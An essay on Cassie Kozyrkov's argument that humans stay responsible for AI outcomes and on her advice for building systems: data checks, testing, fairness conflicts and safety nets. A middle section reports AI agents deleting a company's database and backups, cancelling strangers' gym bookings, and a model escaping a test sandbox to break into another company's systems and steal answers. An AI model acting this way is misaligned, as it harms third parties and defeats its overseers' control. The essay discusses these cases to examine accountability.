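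Kozyrkov also put some of the responsibility on companies in that interview. Fortt complained that chatbots sound equally certain whether they are right or wrong, and she called this "a design choice". A company could ask its system the same question 100 times and tell the user how often each answer came up. This would only measure consistency, so a system that usually names Sydney as the capital of Australia would give that wrong answer a high score. But it would help when the answers varied. Companies mostly don't offer this, she said, because it takes 100 times as much computing and they doubt that customers would value it.

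Her advice to leaders has become blunter. In The KPI Institute's *Exclusive interview* (2025), she calls a non-technical leader who ignores the technology "a hazard" and complains that leaders confuse giving employees AI tools with handing decisions to machines. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, she titled an issue of her newsletter "The Bottleneck Is You". The notes to a January podcast episode, Unblinded with Sean Callagy's *Former Google Chief Decision Scientist Cassie Kozyrkov on AI* (2026), quote her as saying that AI "is not autonomous. It is human decisions all the way through" and as warning about "unskilled wishers with powerful tools".

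Unskilled wishing cannot explain every bad result, and she has come close to admitting this weakness in the comparison with wishes. In Microsoft's *Cassie Kozyrkov on how AI can be a leadership partner* (2025), she accepts that a perfectly worded request sometimes gets a bad answer. She sensibly recommends keeping a human in control of any work "that absolutely has to work".

### When an agent does something nobody chose

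The difficulty is greater with agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with little supervision. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Raghavan and Schneier, 2026) describes one that deleted a company's database and all its backups after hitting a problem during a routine task. Another got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations.

As with the spam filter, the agent in the gym case achieved the goal in a way most people would have ruled out if they had thought of it. But the filter could only block or deliver each message, so a careful manager could have foreseen the trouble in a minute. An agent with internet access can complete a task in so many ways that nobody can list all the bad ones in advance.

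Raghavan and Schneier also describe a July 2026 test in which OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking exercise inside an isolated environment. The model got out onto the internet and then broke into another company's systems to steal the answers.

People made many of the decisions that led to this, from how to train the model to how to isolate it for the test, but nobody had to choose the break-in itself. Citing only human decisions would leave out what an investigator most needs to know, which is why this model behaved this way in these conditions. A hammer's owner never has to explain the hammer's behaviour, so the claim that AI is only a tool explains causes much less well for agents than it did for the image classifiers of 2019.

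Not everyone accepts that greater independence makes AI a different kind of thing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and criticise the habit of treating it like a separate species. Their comparison allows for very large effects, but it does little to explain an agent that finds its own way into a gym's booking system, because electricity doesn't act on its own.

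Kozyrkov's conclusion about responsibility holds despite this objection. In many legal systems, a dog's owner can be liable for a bite that the owner neither ordered nor wanted. In *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) argues that an agent should never be ultimately accountable for a project, because machines, unlike humans, cannot take accountability for their actions. According to an August 2026 article on AIhub, calling agents autonomous can also help people avoid blame, because it treats a system's ability to work unsupervised as if it were moral agency.

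How much blame people deserve still depends on what they could have foreseen and prevented. A team whose agent unexpectedly breaks out of a test has a better excuse than one that uses the same set-up after reading about such a case. The excuse may reduce the blame without removing the duty to repair any damage.

More than one person may also have been able to prevent the harm. In the gym case, the user may have asked only for a place in the class, the developer released an agent that would cancel strangers' bookings to get one, and whoever ran the booking system left a way to do it. The AIhub article notes that the European Union has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, so the law may not quickly settle who is responsible. Kozyrkov's principle rules out all three blaming the agent, but the person who lost a place in the class can't use it to work out which of them to complain to.

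## What does Kozyrkov tell organisations to do, and does it work?

Kozyrkov summarised her advice at the London AI Summit in June 2019. According to VentureBeat, she compared building an AI system to teaching a student and said both need wise goals, relevant and diverse perspectives, well-crafted tests and safety nets. These four principles roughly follow the order of a project. She explains them in more detail in her essays, the most thorough of which deal with the goal.

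### Setting the goal

HackerNoon's *Here's a reality check(list)* contains 22 questions that Kozyrkov wants a team to answer before it starts on algorithms, data and engineering. The first is whether the person running the project understands the business. In the longer version, AI Accelerator Institute's *Getting started with AI*, she calls this person the project's "responsible adult". She recommends that someone who knows the business but has little training in decision-making work with an adviser trained in it.

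The team should then agree what the system will produce and who will use it, before discussing which data to feed in. Kozyrkov warns that engineers who have argued for six hours about whether a variable would help predict something stop asking whether the prediction is worth making. The team should also list everyone the system could harm, and she calls it irresponsible to think about these people only after building it. If the system could strongly affect people's wellbeing, she recommends bringing in an ethicist.

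Next, the decision-maker says how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, as the manager with the spam filter had to, and turns that judgement into a score. When people's wellbeing is at stake, a panel of experts should look for harmful ways to get a good score, such as blocking every email.

The last job is to set the minimum performance for launch and promise to scrap the system if it falls short. Kozyrkov wants this done before the work starts because people grow fond of what they have made. She imagines a team that builds a system that is 12 per cent accurate and then sets the minimum at 10 per cent. Her advice is good, but a system could meet a minimum for average performance and still fail a small group, so the team needs a minimum for each group.

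Kozyrkov also says that an organisation planning to second-guess its decision-maker has chosen the wrong person. This makes it clear who is responsible. But a decision-maker whom nobody can overrule is free to break the promise, so someone else needs the power to stop the launch.

### Checking the examples

Once the goal is clear, the team can ask where its data came from and whether they match the supplier's description. It can then run a distribution check, which compares the make-up of the training data with the people the system will serve. Kozyrkov calls this check the "bare minimum". The team lists the characteristics that might affect the results, estimates how common each is among future users, and looks for differences in the training data.

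Checking each characteristic separately can miss a serious gap in the data. Suppose half of a phone company's customers are women and half have darker skin. The company trains its face-unlocking software on 500 darker-skinned men and 500 lighter-skinned women. The data match the customers on sex and on skin colour, but include no darker-skinned women. The company should have compared combinations of characteristics. But six characteristics with four categories each make 4,096 combinations. Even 10,000 photographs would average fewer than three per combination, so someone has to decide which combinations matter.

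Filling a gap can be difficult too. Alice Xiang, who leads AI ethics at Sony, gives an example in *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (2024). In 2018 IBM selected a varied set of faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr so researchers could check their systems for bias. IBM then faced a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy law for using people's faces without proper consent, and withdrew the collection. Asking people for their ethnicity to run the check can also worry them, and ethnic categories differ between countries.

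Kozyrkov wants people of different backgrounds to examine the examples, because they are more likely to notice different problems. In London she called diversity "a must-have -- not a nice-to-have". Xiang describes a case where it might have helped. In 2012 a Boston start-up launched StreetBump, an app that used phone sensors to find potholes. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app undercounted potholes there. A reviewer from one of those neighbourhoods might have predicted this before anyone collected data.

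Kozyrkov also tells builders to give the people they will affect "a voice". In Boston, consulting residents could have had the same benefit as hiring them. But under her arrangement, the decision-maker can hear an objection and launch anyway.

Careful thinking also has limits, whoever does it. In *The Foreseeability Paradox* (2026), Sunayana Rane argues that humans cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, and that those who could foresee it with enough time and resources currently have the least incentive to try. A varied team has a good chance of thinking of smartphone ownership, because it is a fact about people, but a trained model's strange mistakes are harder to predict, and the team may discover them only by testing.

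### Who looks after the data?

Data stewardship means giving people responsibility for how an organisation collects, documents, checks and maintains its data. This includes keeping raw data with their processing code, as Kozyrkov prefers, and documenting both. If Ann, the fictional data scientist who filled in missing years of experience, had done this, a colleague could have found and reversed the step that harmed older applicants.

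In *Data science… without any data?!* (2020), Kozyrkov tells anyone considering a post as head of data science to ask who is responsible for making sure the team has data. She also suggests negotiating for ways to hold the data engineers accountable. She is writing mainly about the supply of data, but an organisation could also ask who is responsible for data quality.

Google researchers had good reason to recommend stewardship in 2021. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in the United States, India, and East and West Africa for *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*. The practitioners worked in areas where mistakes can endanger living things, such as maternal health, and 92 per cent of them had experienced a "data cascade", in which a problem with data causes further problems later in a project.

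A summary by gunnhildsp in *Data excellence as a first-class citizen of AI* lists four types of cascade. The most common began when the world changed, for example when a sensor drifted or a new law altered people's behaviour. A second type began when developers made judgements that needed a subject expert, such as what counted as a correct label. A third arose because some field workers had little training in data and had other duties that came first. Poor documentation caused the fourth, which teams often discovered by chance.

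The teams with the fewest cascades documented their data clearly, worked closely with experts and field workers, ran their models often and monitored incoming data. This supports much of Kozyrkov's advice, although interviews cannot prove that these habits caused the better results. It also shows that her four principles should include monitoring after launch, because a test before launch cannot detect a sensor that starts to drift a year later.

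Organisations still disagree about who should oversee data quality. A survey by the research firm BARC found that 46 per cent of companies rely on business process owners, the managers in charge of a particular activity, to oversee data quality for AI. *Data Governance Visionaries*, a blog post by the data-quality software vendor Anomalo, cites this figure but concludes that data quality should not have a single owner.

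When ownership is shared, everyone can easily assume that someone else has checked. But naming one person can be unfair if that person has little power. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a recent interview study of 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management who had to explain and defend AI systems' decisions. The title comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, who compared such workers to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common this is, but a data steward without the authority to delay a launch could easily end up in the same position.

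### Testing on new examples

Kozyrkov tells teams to test a system on relevant examples it has not seen. Otherwise they may miss overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on anything else. A student who has memorised last year's exam may likewise do well on the same questions without understanding the subject. Teams also need to keep some of the unseen examples back until the end, because a team that keeps adjusting its system to improve the same test score will gradually fit it to the test.

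Testing a system on new examples is not enough if they resemble the old ones too closely. In *Whose Fault Is It When AI Makes Mistakes?* (2020), Kozyrkov describes building a system to distinguish two cats, Tesla and Huxley. A radiator appeared in the background of every photograph of Tesla and none of Huxley. The system learned to detect the radiator, so it did well on new photographs with the same pattern but would have failed when the cats moved to another flat. Her rule is "If you didn't test it, don't trust it", and she applies it separately to each environment, group of users and kind of data.

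The number of test cases matters as well. If a system gets 1 per cent of cases wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen cases is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A perfect result on 300 cases is therefore fairly good evidence that the error rate is below 1 per cent. But a system that gets 10 per cent wrong has about a 4 per cent chance of a perfect result on 30 cases. If a test of 1,000 people includes only 30 from some group, the system could get all 30 right and still have an error rate of nearly 10 per cent for that group.

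### When two fair standards conflict

Suppose a lender uses a system to flag applicants who are likely to miss repayments. The lender has good data, tests the system on plenty of new cases from each of two groups, and finds the same error rates in both. In each group, the system flags 80 per cent of the applicants who would miss repayments and 10 per cent of those who would pay on time. Half the applicants in group A would miss repayments, compared with 20 per cent in group B.

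| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would miss repayments | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 50 | 80 |
| Share of flags that are right | 400 ÷ 450 = 89% | 160 ÷ 240 = 67% |

In each group, the system wrongly flags 10 per cent of the applicants who would pay on time, so it is fair by that standard. But one in three flagged applicants from group B would have paid on time, compared with one in nine from group A. If the lender refuses every flagged applicant, group B can reasonably complain that its flags are less reliable.

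Suppose the lender could make the flags equally reliable by cutting group B's wrong flags from 80 to 20, while still catching the same 160 people. Only 2.5 per cent of group B's good payers would then get a wrong flag, compared with 10 per cent of group A's. Group A could then complain that its good payers are four times as likely to lose a loan.

As Xiang explains, researchers have proved that some common measures of fairness conflict in this way whenever the groups have different underlying rates, unless the system makes no mistakes. A distribution check cannot resolve the conflict, because the data in this example already represent both groups accurately.

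Kozyrkov warns that automated distribution checks "only go so far". In the lender's case, a person still has to decide which complaint is more serious and ask why group A misses more repayments. If earlier lenders charged its members higher interest, the lender may not want to treat the difference as a fact about their reliability. The law may also limit the remedies available. Xiang points out that American courts might find it illegal to set different thresholds for different racial groups, even to reduce bias.

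### Building safety nets

Kozyrkov expects mistakes however good the goal, data and tests are. She told her London audience that an A+ student can be more dangerous than a C student, because people expect the C student to make mistakes and prepare for them. The A+ student's first mistake may come later and be catastrophic.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. The C system gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, but staff check every case and catch 95 of the mistakes, so 5 do harm. The A+ system gets only 10 wrong, but its owner has stopped checking it, so all 10 do harm.

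One man had set his smart camera and lock to keep out unfamiliar faces. The system mistook him for the picture of Batman on his T-shirt and didn't unlock the door. The lock also accepted a PIN, which is a good safety net because it doesn't depend on the camera. Kozyrkov also suggests sending unusual inputs to a person for review. In an undated talk, *Staying Safe in the AI Future*, she recommends the approach of site reliability engineers, who keep large websites running by planning for failures.

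The comparison with students can mislead people about where to put the safety net. A teacher who sees a student solve calculus problems can usually trust that student with addition. Schneier on Security's *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* explains that people tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge, while AI mistakes are stranger. A Carnegie Mellon textbook chapter, *Planning for Mistakes*, gives the example of a driverless train whose software detects adults on the track but misses children, because the training data contained no children. A safety net that covers only the cases people find difficult would not protect the children.

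Many organisations rely on human approval as a safeguard, but it can be much weaker than PIN. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) describes a recruiter who makes the final choice from an AI-prepared shortlist. If the software picks 20 of 500 applicants, the recruiter can reject a bad candidate but never sees the other 480. Vincze (2026), in *Who’s in control of your business?*, describes review by someone without the time, training or authority to challenge the AI as "accountability theater". The recruiter could do better by regularly reading a random sample of the rejected applications without seeing the software's scores.

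### Data that nobody can read, and models that others built

Kozyrkov's advice on examining data works best for a team with a dataset of manageable size. Ciston (2025) points out in *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* that many datasets are too large to check by hand. One person looking at a billion images for a second each would need about 150 working years.

Looking at a random sample is practical and will reveal common problems, such as too few women in the images, but it is much worse at finding rare ones. If one image in 100,000 is harmful, a billion images include 10,000 harmful ones, but a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing none. Software can screen everything, but only for problems that its makers know how to detect. Data that passes the screening can therefore still make a model behave in ways its developers did not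 intend, so they have to test the trained model as well.

A company that buys a model usually cannot examine the training data. It can ask the supplier for a datasheet, a document that describes who made a dataset, how and why they made it, and which uses they recommend. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed making datasheets standard practice. A supplier's description is useful, but it does not replace testing.

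The buyer can still test the model on its own cases. An employer considering software that scores job applications could take 200 old ones, make copies that differ only in the applicant's name, and see whether the scores change. It could also compare the scores with how well the people it hired did the job. It should repeat the tests whenever the supplier updates the model. Under Kozyrkov's rule for tools, anyone who uses one in a setting where nobody has verified that it is safe is to blame for the resulting mess.

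The buyer also controls the setting, as the British police did when they chose the threshold for a face match. But a rejected applicant may demand an explanation that the employer cannot give. Piernot warns in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. The buyer should ask for that evidence before signing the contract, when it can still choose another supplier. The contract can require the supplier to record which version of the model scored each application, what information it used and what score it gave.
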